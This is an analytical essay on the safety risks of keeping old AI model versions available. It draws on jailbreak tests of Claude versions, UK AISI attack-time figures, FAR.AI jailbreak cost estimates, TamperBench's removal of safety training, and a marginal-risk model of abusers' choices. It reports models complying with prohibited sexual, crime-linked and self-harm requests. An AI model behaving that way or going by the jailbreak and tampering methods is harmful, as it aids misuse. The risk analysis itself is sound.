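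The most direct evidence comes from 293 days of internet scans by SentinelOne, a security company, and Censys, a firm that maps machines connected to the internet. They looked for computers running Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models at home or at work. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports 175,108 such machines in 130 countries. About 63,000, or 36 percent, appeared only once. A core of roughly 23,000 appeared repeatedly and accounted for about three-quarters of all sightings.

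The machines mostly ran the same few families of models. Llama was the most common, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, whether the researchers counted machines, sightings or days. Google had released Gemma 3 in March 2025, so Gemma2 ranked third during months when users could have downloaded its successor for free. The average number of models on a machine rose from three in March to four by the autumn. This is consistent with people adding new models without deleting old ones, but the machines in the later scans may instead have belonged to more enthusiastic users. Most copies were compressed, with 4-bit formats making up 72 percent of the total.

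Few of the machines showed visible signs of misuse. The researchers found at least 201, about one in 870, with standing instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. They could read these instructions on only some machines, so the true number is higher. For 16 to 19 percent of the machines, depending on the method, they could not tell what kind of network they were on. A developer that wanted to warn the owners of a vulnerable model would have trouble finding many of them.

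By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so an outside scan can detect it only if the owner has changed that setting. The 175,108 machines are therefore the ones whose owners exposed them, by choice or by mistake, and there could be far more private installations. The scan also left out people who use other programs. Some machines may have been counted more than once, since home internet connections often change address. The results list model families rather than exact versions, so they don't show how many owners of a Llama model had the latest one.

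The evidence shows that large numbers of people still run superseded open-weight models, but it is too weak to estimate how many, or how quickly use of a particular version declines. OpenAI could work out both from its own records for any snapshot it has sold.

### The uses of a model that nobody can withdraw

The same permanence also helps people with honest purposes, such as scientists who need to repeat each other's experiments. A researcher who published results about gpt-4-0314, which OpenAI has shut down, can no longer check them on the company's standard service. With an open-weight model, another researcher can download the same file years later and run the same test. Tse and colleagues note that this allows outsiders to check a developer's claims about its model, though not to repeat the training, which would also require the data and code. Some safety researchers also need the weights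 themselves to study what happens inside a model as it works. Casper and colleagues credit the publication of DeepSeek R1 with letting independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best then available.

Businesses and public bodies gain independence from their suppliers. The hospital in the example above can keep its model for as long as it does the job, and patients' notes never have to leave the building. Bengio and colleagues add that open weights let people adapt models to minority languages and other needs that a big developer might neglect. These users are sometimes the slowest to install a developer's corrections, because they chose the model for its stability.

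Defenders against cyberattacks make a similar case, and their best example is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 intrusion. The Stack reported that hosted models had refused to help the company's staff, whose requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The staff instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on the company's own machines. They used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline of the attack and identify which passwords and keys the intruder had touched.

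Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, the stolen credentials and the attacker's data also stayed inside the company. SC Media quotes the company's advice to other defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident". A hosted service could meet part of this need by approving security teams in advance so that its filters let their work through. But it would still receive their most sensitive data, and it could withdraw the model or change its rules in the middle of an emergency. The example is weaker as an argument for keeping old models in circulation. GLM 5.2 was useful because it was capable and Hugging Face controlled it, so a newer open-weight model would have worked as well.

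Eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, Nvidia announced an alliance to promote open models for defenders. Its members and other companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good but rejected the letter's claim that open access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that the opposite is at least as likely in fields where attack is much easier than defence. Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to hosted models.

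Their disagreement depends on what a particular model can do, and Amodei wants developers to establish that through rigorous testing before release. Z.AI, whose model Hugging Face used, has endorsed much the same approach. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and calls for developers to suspend the release of a red one. If a developer learns only after publication that its model is red, the framework provides no way to recall it. The developer is instead supposed to rely on measures taken by hosting sites and by the people who have to defend against the model.

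## How much safer newer versions are

An old version that stays in use is a safety problem only if its replacement is harder to misuse. Developers generally say it is. Anthropic, for example, says it strengthens its safeguards with each new model. There is good evidence that the best-defended hosted models have become harder to misuse on the most dangerous subjects, especially biological weapons. Elsewhere the gains are smaller or absent, and some newer versions have done worse. A version's age matters much less for open-weight models, because people can remove the safety training from new models as well as old ones.

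### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the April version of a model is safer than the March version it replaced. She sends 200 harmful requests to each and counts the answers that would help a criminal. Comparing the counts is of little use unless she tested both versions the same way.

A researcher comparing an older model with a newer one needs to send both the same requests, because a model may refuse questions about poisons and answer questions about fraud. Developers also revise their test sets, so one year's score may not be comparable with the next year's. Anthropic added subjects to its tests and replaced some requests after releasing Claude Opus 4, so it could not reuse that model's published score for comparison when Opus 4.1 came out a few months later.

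It is harder to put equal effort into attacking each version. People have had longer to find and publish jailbreaks for the March version, so a tester who starts with published jailbreaks has a head start against it. That is fine for measuring how easily a criminal could misuse each version today, but misleading for judging whether the developer's safety training has improved.

The scoring method also affects how safe a model appears. If the tester counts only refusals of harmful requests, a model that refuses everything, including a nurse's question about overdoses, gets a perfect score. A model that agrees to a harmful request may give a vague or wrong answer. Careful testers therefore check how often a model refuses harmless requests and how useful its harmful answers would be.

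The tester also has to decide how to handle external safeguards. To compare the weights, she should put both versions behind the same filters or remove the filters from both. To compare the services people actually use, she should leave each version's own filters in place. Either is reasonable, but her readers need to know which she did, because the answers can differ.

### The Claude test of August 2026

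In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch followed up an independent researcher's discovery by testing whether Anthropic's models would write sexually explicit content, which the company's rules prohibit. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with all ten direct requests, according to 凤凰网. A jailbreak also worked on Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and the much older Opus 3, but failed on Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, the newest model at the time. An outside AI safety researcher reviewed TechCrunch's approach and considered it reasonable.

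All three vulnerable models stayed available through Anthropic's API, and two were also available through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026) argued that a model's age is no excuse while so many people can still access it, and customers were still using Opus 4.6 heavily. Anthropic formally retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it open to the public, partly because many users and researchers find it compelling.

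Ten requests are enough to establish something about Opus 4.6. If the model complies with a fraction p of requests like these, the chance that it complies with ten in a row is p¹⁰. For p = 0.74, that gives:

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

A model that complied less than about three-quarters of the time would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing TechCrunch's result. More requests of the same kind would have made the estimate more precise without changing the conclusion.

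But those ten requests all concerned one subject, which TechCrunch chose because someone had already found a weakness there. The results don't show how Opus 4.6 responds to questions about nerve agents. 凤凰网 gives a count only for Opus 4.6, so it's unclear how much the newer models improved. One jailbreak stopped working on them, but they may have other weaknesses that people have had less time to find.

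Anthropic replied that weak protection against adult content in old models does not imply equally weak protection in higher-risk areas such as cyberattacks, which have separate safeguards. It also said that adult or romantic role-play accounts for less than 0.1 percent of conversations with Claude. The point about separate safeguards is sound, since a filter built to detect work on biological weapons will not flag sexual content. However, Anthropic's reply does not establish whether Opus 4.6 is as hard to misuse for a cyberattack as Opus 5, which matters most in deciding whether to keep the older model.

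The researcher had reported the problem through Anthropic's reward programme for people who find flaws and by email to its user safety team. Emails that TechCrunch saw showed only an automatic reply. Anthropic had explained in July that it grades jailbreaks by how much harm they could do, and that it may respond to milder ones mainly by monitoring more closely. This is a defensible way to use limited staff time, but some Claude users are children. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 3 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used it, although its terms require users to be adults.

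### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best evidence of progress on more dangerous subjects comes from the British government's testers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures a system's resistance by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The institute compared two leading systems that came out six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. Its expert broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. In minutes, the ratio is:

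(7 × 60) / 10 = 42

The institute rounds this to 40. It does not name the systems or their developers, so the second may not be a newer version of the first. The result shows how much the best available protection improved in half a year, which is slightly different from how much one company improved its own system between versions.

In that period, several developers used new methods to train their models to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations in real time, and worked harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks. The institute's figures do not separate the effect of the training, which is in the new weights, from that of the monitoring, which could also protect older versions.

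In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". On one model, his team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A newer version can therefore be far better protected on one subject and hardly better on the rest. Anthropic's older Claude models, similarly, could be weak on adult content and strong on biology, so a new model's strong biology results don't show that it resists requests for help with fraud.

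Models do not become much more resistant to attack simply by becoming more capable. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition. In a straight-line fit, the scores accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the gains in resistance mainly to companies' investment in safeguards.

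The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. If an expert spends seven hours finding one and publishes it, other people can copy it in minutes. The first system took so little time to jailbreak because someone had already published a suitable attack. An old version's weights stay the same while people publish more attacks, so the version probably becomes easier to misuse as it ages, unless its operator keeps updating the filters.

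The choice of developer can matter even more than the choice of version. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, applied the same automated attacks to models from four companies and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. As *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains, developers had usually compared each model with its own predecessor, which can reveal improvement but not whether the model is secure. The test in July 2026 produced these estimates:

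| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one covering every subject tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

The highest figure is at least 240 times the $58 for Grok 4.5. All four companies were selling these models at the time, so a criminal blocked by the best-defended one could switch to a competitor's model and did not need to look for an old version. FAR.AI warns that its estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort and uses FAR.AI's software, and that an expert would probably find many more ways around the safeguards.

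### Developers' own comparisons

Most direct comparisons between a model and its predecessor come from the developer. They usually appear in a system card, a document that describes the tests a developer ran on a model before releasing it. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76 percent of requests that clearly broke its rules. Opus 4 scored between 97 and 98 percent. The gap looks trivial until one counts the failures, which fell from between 2 and 3 percent of requests to 1.24 percent. The reduction was therefore somewhere between:

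1 − 1.24/2 = 38 percent and 1 − 1.24/3 = 59 percent

Opus 4.1 gave roughly half as many harmful answers, which is a real improvement. But Anthropic made the requests only in English and judged a single response to each. A flaw that appeared only in another language, like the imaginary one in the first section, would not have affected the score. The test also doesn't show what happens when someone tries again after a refusal. Anthropic has since made a similar criticism. A paper it published in November 2026, described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations.

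Later system cards report smaller differences. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in tests of harmful requests, child safety and several other subjects. The similar scores don't prove that the two are equally hard to jailbreak, because an easy test can't show much improvement when both versions already refuse almost every simple harmful request. Anyone who wants to retire Opus 4.8 on safety grounds therefore needs evidence from harder tests.

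A new version may also be designed to help with more. Opus 5's safeguards let all users search source code for security flaws, while Claude Fable 5's did not. Anthropic made the change to help people who defend computer systems. Opus 5's safeguards still block searches for flaws in finished programs whose source code is unavailable, because attackers do more of that work. Opus 5 would have scored as less safe on a test that counted every answer about security flaws as a failure, even though Anthropic had decided that the benefit to defenders was worth the risk.

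Whether a newer version is safer can depend on which safeguards are running, so a report has to state them. Anthropic found that, with external safeguards off, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of the company's cyberattack tests. With the safeguards on, the two performed about the same. The newer model's weights would therefore be more dangerous if stolen, even though the service sold to customers was no more dangerous than before.

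Which of two versions is safer can also depend on the task. The Decoder's *Anthropics Claude Sonnet 4.6 arrives with smarter search and coding skills* reports that Sonnet 4.6 resists prompt injection much better than Sonnet 4.5. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a web page or document so that a model will follow them instead of its user's. But when Sonnet 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, it completed simple spreadsheet tasks that were plainly connected to crime. It refused the same tasks in a text conversation, so a text-only test would have missed the problem. Opus 4.6 did the same.

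Resistance to prompt injection mainly protects users from outsiders and does little to protect the public from malicious users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model resists prompt injection better than Opus 5 and had the best score to date on an automated test of behaviour in thousands of simulated situations. The company also found it much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed its limits. These results are good reasons to prefer Opus 5.5, but they are weak evidence that a criminal would find it harder to misuse.

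### Newer versions that did worse

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5 about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. According to Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, GPT-5 gave harmful content in 63 of 120 responses and GPT-4o in 52. GPT-5 also complied with several requests that GPT-4o had refused, including one for a fictional suicide note.

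The overall difference is 11 responses, or about 9 percentage points. If each response is an independent trial, like the toss of a coin, the standard error of that difference is:

√(0.525 × 0.475/120 + 0.433 × 0.567/120) ≈ 0.064

The 95 percent confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from roughly −3 to +22 percentage points. This is some evidence that GPT-5 was worse, but the two models could also have been about equally bad. GPT-5 was not clearly safer on these subjects, although OpenAI was promoting it as an advance in safety.

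OpenAI objected that the group had tested GPT-5 through the API, without ChatGPT's extra protections, and before the company made improvements in early October. Those improvements included an updated GPT-5 model and a system that sends sensitive conversations to safer models. The objection is a fair defence of ChatGPT but is less reassuring about the API, because chatbots that other companies build on it don't automatically get ChatGPT's protections.

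A new version of a model can be more or less safe than the one it replaces. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4 had become less willing to answer sensitive questions, while GPT-3.5 had become more willing. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI reversed in April 2025 is a later example of a change for the worse. Retiring an old version could therefore make some problems worse, and a developer has to test both versions to find out.

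### Why age matters less for open weights

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can alter it, so the important measure is how safe a version remains after someone tries to make it unsafe. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI led the study, which was presented at a conference in South Korea in August 2026.

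The team tampered with each model in nine ways. With each method, it tried up to 40 settings per model and kept the most harmful result, as a determined attacker would. It scored answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were.

The team also required the model to stay useful, so it discarded any result in which the model lost more than 10 percent of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this rule, the study would have exaggerated the danger, because a model may agree to any harmful request but answer too poorly to be much help to a criminal. When the researchers tried only to maximise harmful answers, one Qwen model's accuracy fell from 59 to 18 percent.

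All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the most effective tampering. Among models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defences, the worst scores fell between 0.86 and 0.90. That range includes an 8-billion-weight model from Meta's Llama 3, published in 2024, and one from Alibaba's Qwen3, published in 2025. Hossain and colleagues did not set out to compare models by age, and these two come from different developers, so they are not successive versions of one product. Still, if newer safety training were much harder to remove, the newer model should have scored noticeably lower, and it did not.

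The tampering also narrowed the existing differences between models. One Mistral model was already fairly willing to help with harmful requests, scoring 0.64 before the tampering and 0.90 afterwards. That was the highest score, but only just above those of models that other developers had trained more heavily to refuse.

The researchers also compared models that had completed only the first stage of training with versions that had received further training, which usually includes safety training. After tampering, the further-trained versions tended to be slightly less harmful in the Qwen3 family but slightly more harmful in the Llama family, apparently because the Llama models gave better answers once they had stopped refusing. Further training therefore did not consistently protect against someone willing to alter the weights.

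The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* calls the 21 models "leading." They are popular, but the word could mislead readers about their abilities, since none had more than 8 billion weights and the strongest open-weight models are far larger. In initial tests, two bigger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, scored 0.88 and 0.93, so their size evidently didn't protect them. But the scores measure how willing and convincing a model is, so they don't show whether any of these models would give a criminal much practical help.

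Hossain and colleagues also confirmed that users can weaken safety training by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless material made models more likely to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. The hospital that fine-tuned a model on medical notes could therefore start from the developer's safest version and end up with a less safe one.

People who lack the skill to remove a model's safety training can download a copy that someone else has modified. Hugging Face hosts many such copies, and some are labeled as modified in the model's name. Searching for those names gives only a minimum count, because other modified models are unlabeled or never published. When a developer releases a new version with stronger refusals, volunteers can modify that one too, so even unskilled users may not need to keep the old version for long.

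Davies reports much less progress on open-weight models than on hosted ones, and a summary of his talk says the open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise. The UK AI Security Institute says attacks on open-weight models took about as long as attacks on poorly defended hosted models. So an open-weight model is not always easier to misuse than a hosted one.

Newer open-weight versions can still be safer for the many people who run them unaltered. A company that downloads a model for customer service doesn't want to remove its refusals, and it benefits if the model also resists manipulation by outsiders. Models differ widely in that resistance. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, began publishing independent results in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts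 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, compared with 2.3 percent against Google's hosted Gemini 4 Argon. Both models were recent, so a company choosing between them would learn little from their release dates.

Someone willing to alter a model's weights would want a newer version mainly because it can usually do more. Sirisha Rambhatla, who directs the Waterloo laboratory, notes that the leading open-weight models are often not far behind the best closed ones, and that removing their safety features has greater consequences as they become more powerful. If an attacker can remove refusals from the older and newer versions with similar effort, the newer, more capable one is likely to be more dangerous.

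## When an old version adds to misuse risk

An old version that is much easier to misuse than its replacement may still add no misuse risk if the people who would misuse it have another model that serves them just as well. To know whether withdrawing the old version would reduce harm, a developer has to work out what those people would do instead.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the usual way to frame this question in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They measure the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the deliberate misuse they add compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. The same idea applies to an old version, whose marginal risk is the difference in misuse between a world where people can still use it and one where they can't, with everything else left in place.

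Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without the model. She then asks what the model adds, how easily defenders could adapt, and which assumptions her answer depends on. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They note that an incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't show by itself that open models make society less safe.

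They also applied the method to two harms. They found that open-weight models added considerable risk of sexual images of real people being made without their consent, but little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for it and defenders could use the same models. The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an analyst might not reach it today.

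Such an answer can quickly become outdated, as research on biological weapons shows. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which access to language models was not significantly better than internet access for finding the information an attacker would need. Over the next year, the models changed much more than web search did. Bengio and colleagues report that by then several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

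### The abuser's choice

A simple model helps in thinking about substitution. Suppose a person wants help with a harmful task and has access to several AI models. The value of each one to him is:

V = C × r − k

C is the value of the model's capability for his task. The share of his harmful requests that get a usable answer is r, and k is the cost of access, which includes money, effort and the risk of being caught. He picks the model with the highest V. If its operator withdraws it, he moves to the next best, so the old version's marginal risk is:

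V(old version) − V(best alternative), or zero if the old version was not his first choice

The numbers below are invented, on an arbitrary scale.

| Model | C | r | k | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old hosted version | 60 | 0.5 | 5 | 60 × 0.5 − 5 = 25 |
| New hosted version | 90 | 0.1 | 5 | 90 × 0.1 − 5 = 4 |
| Open-weight model without refusals | 20 | 1 | 5 | 20 × 1 − 5 = 15 |

The would-be misuser chooses the old hosted version because the new one, though 50% more capable, refuses nine requests in ten. If the developer retires the old version, he moves to the open-weight model, and the value of his best option falls from 25 to 15. A developer that compared only its own two versions would have expected a fall to 4, overestimating the benefit of retirement by about a factor of two.

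Now suppose that someone publishes a better open-weight model, with C = 45. Its value to him is:

45 × 1 − 5 = 40

He has already left the old hosted version, so retiring it changes nothing for him, but honest customers who depend on it still have to rewrite and retest their software. With these numbers, retirement has no benefit once the open-weight model reaches C = 30, where its value of 25 equals the old version's.

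The formula treats refusals as a fixed discount, though a person can always ask again. If each attempt on the new version has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one usable answer in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If nobody were monitoring his requests, he could get much more out of the new version by trying repeatedly. But monitoring is supposed to catch patterns like ten refused requests about the same poison, so each attempt also raises k. The protection from a low r therefore depends partly on whether the operator reads its alerts.

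### Harms that need a minimum capability

Multiplying C by r implies that a model half as capable is half as useful. This is roughly true for writing scam emails but clearly false for making a nerve agent, because instructions that are two-thirds right may produce nothing. Tse and colleagues call the abilities that determine whether a harm can happen "bottleneck capabilities".

The example changes a good deal if the task requires a minimum C. Suppose that minimum is 50 and the best open-weight model has reached 45. In the simple model, retiring the old hosted version at this stage was pointless. Here the open-weight model can't do the task even if it never refuses, so the abuser's best option is the old hosted version, at 25. Retiring it leaves him with the new version, at 4, which is a loss of 21 points.

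The old version doesn't add to misuse risk when the task is easy. If he wants a scam email that any model with a C of 15 can write, the hosted models' extra capability doesn't help him, so all three models effectively have C = 15. The value to him is then 2.5 for the old hosted version, −3.5 for the new one and 10 for the open-weight model, so he is already using the open-weight model.

So an old hosted version adds most to misuse risk when it can do tasks that no open-weight model can. A developer thinking of retiring one needs to know whether any of those tasks could cause serious harm, and can't learn this from general test scores.

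One test of biological knowledge suggests that the band can be narrow. Zhang describes the checks OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory skills and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk, the open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Someone who lost access to a hosted model of that generation would have lost very little, at least on this measure. However, the best models were also within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, and a test that leaves so little room for higher scores may not show differences that matter in a real laboratory.

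### Skilled and unskilled abusers

The example also assumes a single kind of abuser. Tse and colleagues distinguish four: ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools, skilled developers who can fine-tune a model on one machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to an AI developer's. Zhang prefers to describe abusers by six attributes (technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time) and criticises risk assessments for routinely leaving their assumptions about abusers unstated.

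Consider someone who has never run a model on his own computer. Buying the equipment and learning to use it might raise his k for the open-weight model from 5 to 20, which reduces its value to:

20 × 1 − 20 = 0

Retiring the old hosted version now reduces the value he can get from 25 to 4. Suppose an expert at jailbreaks gets usable answers to 70 percent of her requests from the old version and 50 percent from the new one. The old version is worth 60 × 0.7 − 5 = 37 to her and the new one 90 × 0.5 − 5 = 40, so she already prefers the new one and loses nothing when the old one is retired. Retirement, like most safeguards, works best against people with little skill.

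Unskilled people can also download models whose refusals others have already removed. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", a common label for them. An amateur's k may therefore be closer to 5 than to 20 for a small model. The largest open-weight models still need substantial computing power and expertise, and Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. An amateur's alternative to an old hosted version is therefore often a compressed model on a laptop, which is much less capable than the best published model.

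Governments are at the other end of the range. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Customers were still using that version heavily six months later. A state programme has the staff to modify an open-weight model, so it would lose less than an amateur if Anthropic retired Opus 4.6, unless the open-weight models were not good enough at something it needed.

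Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine a closely related argument in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some AI companies reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker ones, on the grounds that abusers could use the competitor's model anyway. Williams and colleagues reply that weakening safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if abusers know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. They doubt that the first two conditions always hold, and they think the third is unlikely to.

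All of this applies to an operator that keeps an old version on sale because abusers "could use something else". An abuser who has heard of Claude but not of GLM may know of no substitute. A bigger problem is that the formula scores models one at a time, while an abuser can combine them. He could use the new hosted version for the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a job, and the old one for the few steps that the new one refuses. The old version would then add to the risk even if some other model beat it on V.

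The formula also doesn't cover accidents. Williams and colleagues note that harms such as bad health advice, or help with a suicide attempt, probably grow with the number of people exposed. A person in distress is not searching for the most compliant model on the market, so moving them to a safer version helps even if many less safe models remain available.

### Old models that become more capable

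A version's weights stay the same, but C can rise. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power to work out an answer. Anyone who holds an old model's weights can try these techniques on it, and can also connect it to a search tool or a library of documents. Tse and colleagues warn that a model trained without dangerous material can still use that material when someone supplies it along with the question.

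They conclude that a developer should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it, and should repeat its tests when the available tools change. In the example, the open-weight model's rise from 20 to 45 came from a new release, but better software around the old file could have produced part of it. An assessment made on the day of release can therefore go out of date even if the weights stay the same.

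Abusers have less room to improve an old hosted version, because the operator decides whether to offer fine-tuning. Customers can still build better software around the version through the API.

Defences improve too, which can make an old model less useful to an attacker. If defenders use AI to find flaws in a program and repair them, a model that can find only those flaws is no longer much help in attacking the program. Tse and colleagues also mention the checks that DNA manufacturers run on the sequences customers order. These checks make advice about building a virus less useful, whether it comes from an old model or a new one.

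Whether an old model becomes less dangerous over time depends on the type of harm. Correct instructions for making a known chemical weapon will still be correct in ten years. An old model's skill at finding software flaws probably loses value fairly quickly, except against hospitals or small firms that never install updates.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

In the simple model, much depends on how soon an open-weight model catches up with a given hosted one. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January (*Open-weight models*). It measured the gap with an index that combines results from many tests. The gap averaged 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had put the lag at three months and about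 7 points.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, looked only at cyber skills. It found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder adds that the open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, and that AISI is worried about defenders having less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

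The lag Epoch measured had grown slightly, while the lag AISI measured had shrunk. Both can be true because they measured different abilities over different periods. On another of Epoch's tests, which uses photographs of half-built furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind. A figure for one skill may not hold for another, such as growing a virus. The gap may also look smaller than it is on public tests, since developers can prepare their models for questions they have already seen.

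Average lags can be especially misleading about the hardest tasks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and recorded how far it got towards a working attack. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models and failed at the hardest levels. Its safeguards did not block the work, so in the formula's terms, r was already close to 1 without any tampering, and C was the remaining obstacle.

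These lags can be set against the lifetimes of hosted models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, will have lasted about 14 months when Anthropic retires it. If it was among the best models when it launched and open-weight models took four to seven months to match it, an equally capable open-weight model existed for this much of its life:

14 − 7 = 7 months, up to 14 − 4 = 10 months

Opus 4.6 launched in February 2026. On the same assumptions, an open-weight model would have matched it between June and September. By August, Anthropic was selling three newer Opus models. There was probably a period when Opus 4.6 was both out of date and ahead of any open-weight model, but it would have lasted a few months at most.

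Anthropic usually promises to keep a model available for at least a year. If large open-weight models lag by about four to seven months, retiring a model after a year no longer takes much away from an abuser who can run one of them. Retirement would limit that abuser more in the first few months after a safer successor appears, but that is when customers have had the least time to move. The models an amateur can run on a laptop are further behind, so retirement can still make a difference to him later.

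### Which models abusers choose

There is no count of the models that criminals actually use, though such a count would be the best check on all this. Bengio and colleagues say that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious these harms are remain limited. For cyberattacks, they cite security analyses by AI companies, which indicate that criminals and groups associated with governments use AI tools in their operations.

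Those analyses come largely from companies looking at their own services, which skews the evidence toward misuse of hosted models. Anthropic discovered the biological misuse of Claude on its own system, and might have had nothing to disclose if the same people had used a downloaded model. Operators also miss a lot of misuse on their own services. Kapoor and colleagues note that searching for software flaws is often legitimate work, so an operator may struggle to distinguish attackers from people doing legitimate security work.

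Some invented numbers show how large the distortion could be. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse hosted models and another 1,000 misuse models on their own machines. Operators catch 10 percent of the hosted group, and investigators come across 0.1 percent of the others, perhaps when the police seize a computer. The public record then contains:

1,000 × 0.1 = 100 hosted cases and 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 local case

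Abusers are evenly split between hosted and downloaded models, but a reader of that record would think they overwhelmingly prefer hosted ones. Tse and colleagues suggest studying the abuse of hosted services to infer what happens with downloaded models. This is a sensible way to learn about methods, but it can't correct the count, and people who choose to work offline may have different aims.

Evidence from the other side is just as incomplete. The 8,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face show what people can get, but many who download them may only want a chatbot that swears. The scan by SentinelOne and Censys could not detect machines that were properly closed to the internet. Kapoor and colleagues found advertisements on criminal marketplaces for tools that supposedly found software flaws automatically, but could not tell whether the tools used open-weight models. Evidence on image models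 is more complete because investigators can study the pictures that circulate.

Hosted cases show that some people with seriously harmful aims use hosted models even though capable open-weight ones are free to download and the operator might see them. They may want the extra capability, find the service easier, or not have thought much about the choice. Any of these reasons would mean that abusers don't always move smoothly to the next best model, as the formula assumes they do, and that closing off a hosted version can stop some of them.

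Operators could do much better than this with records they already have. A developer could publish each version's share of the accounts banned for serious misuse next to its share of ordinary traffic. If Opus 4.6 had 7 percent of the traffic and 30 percent of the bans (again, invented figures), that would strongly suggest that abusers were seeking it out. It wouldn't prove it, since a version with weaker refusals might also produce more abuse that the operator's filters can recognise.

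### Small increases that add up

Critics of marginal risk object that it can make every decision look harmless while the total danger grows. If each new model is 5 percent riskier than the last, and each developer compares its model only with what is already available, nobody sees more than a 5 percent increase. After ten releases the total is:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

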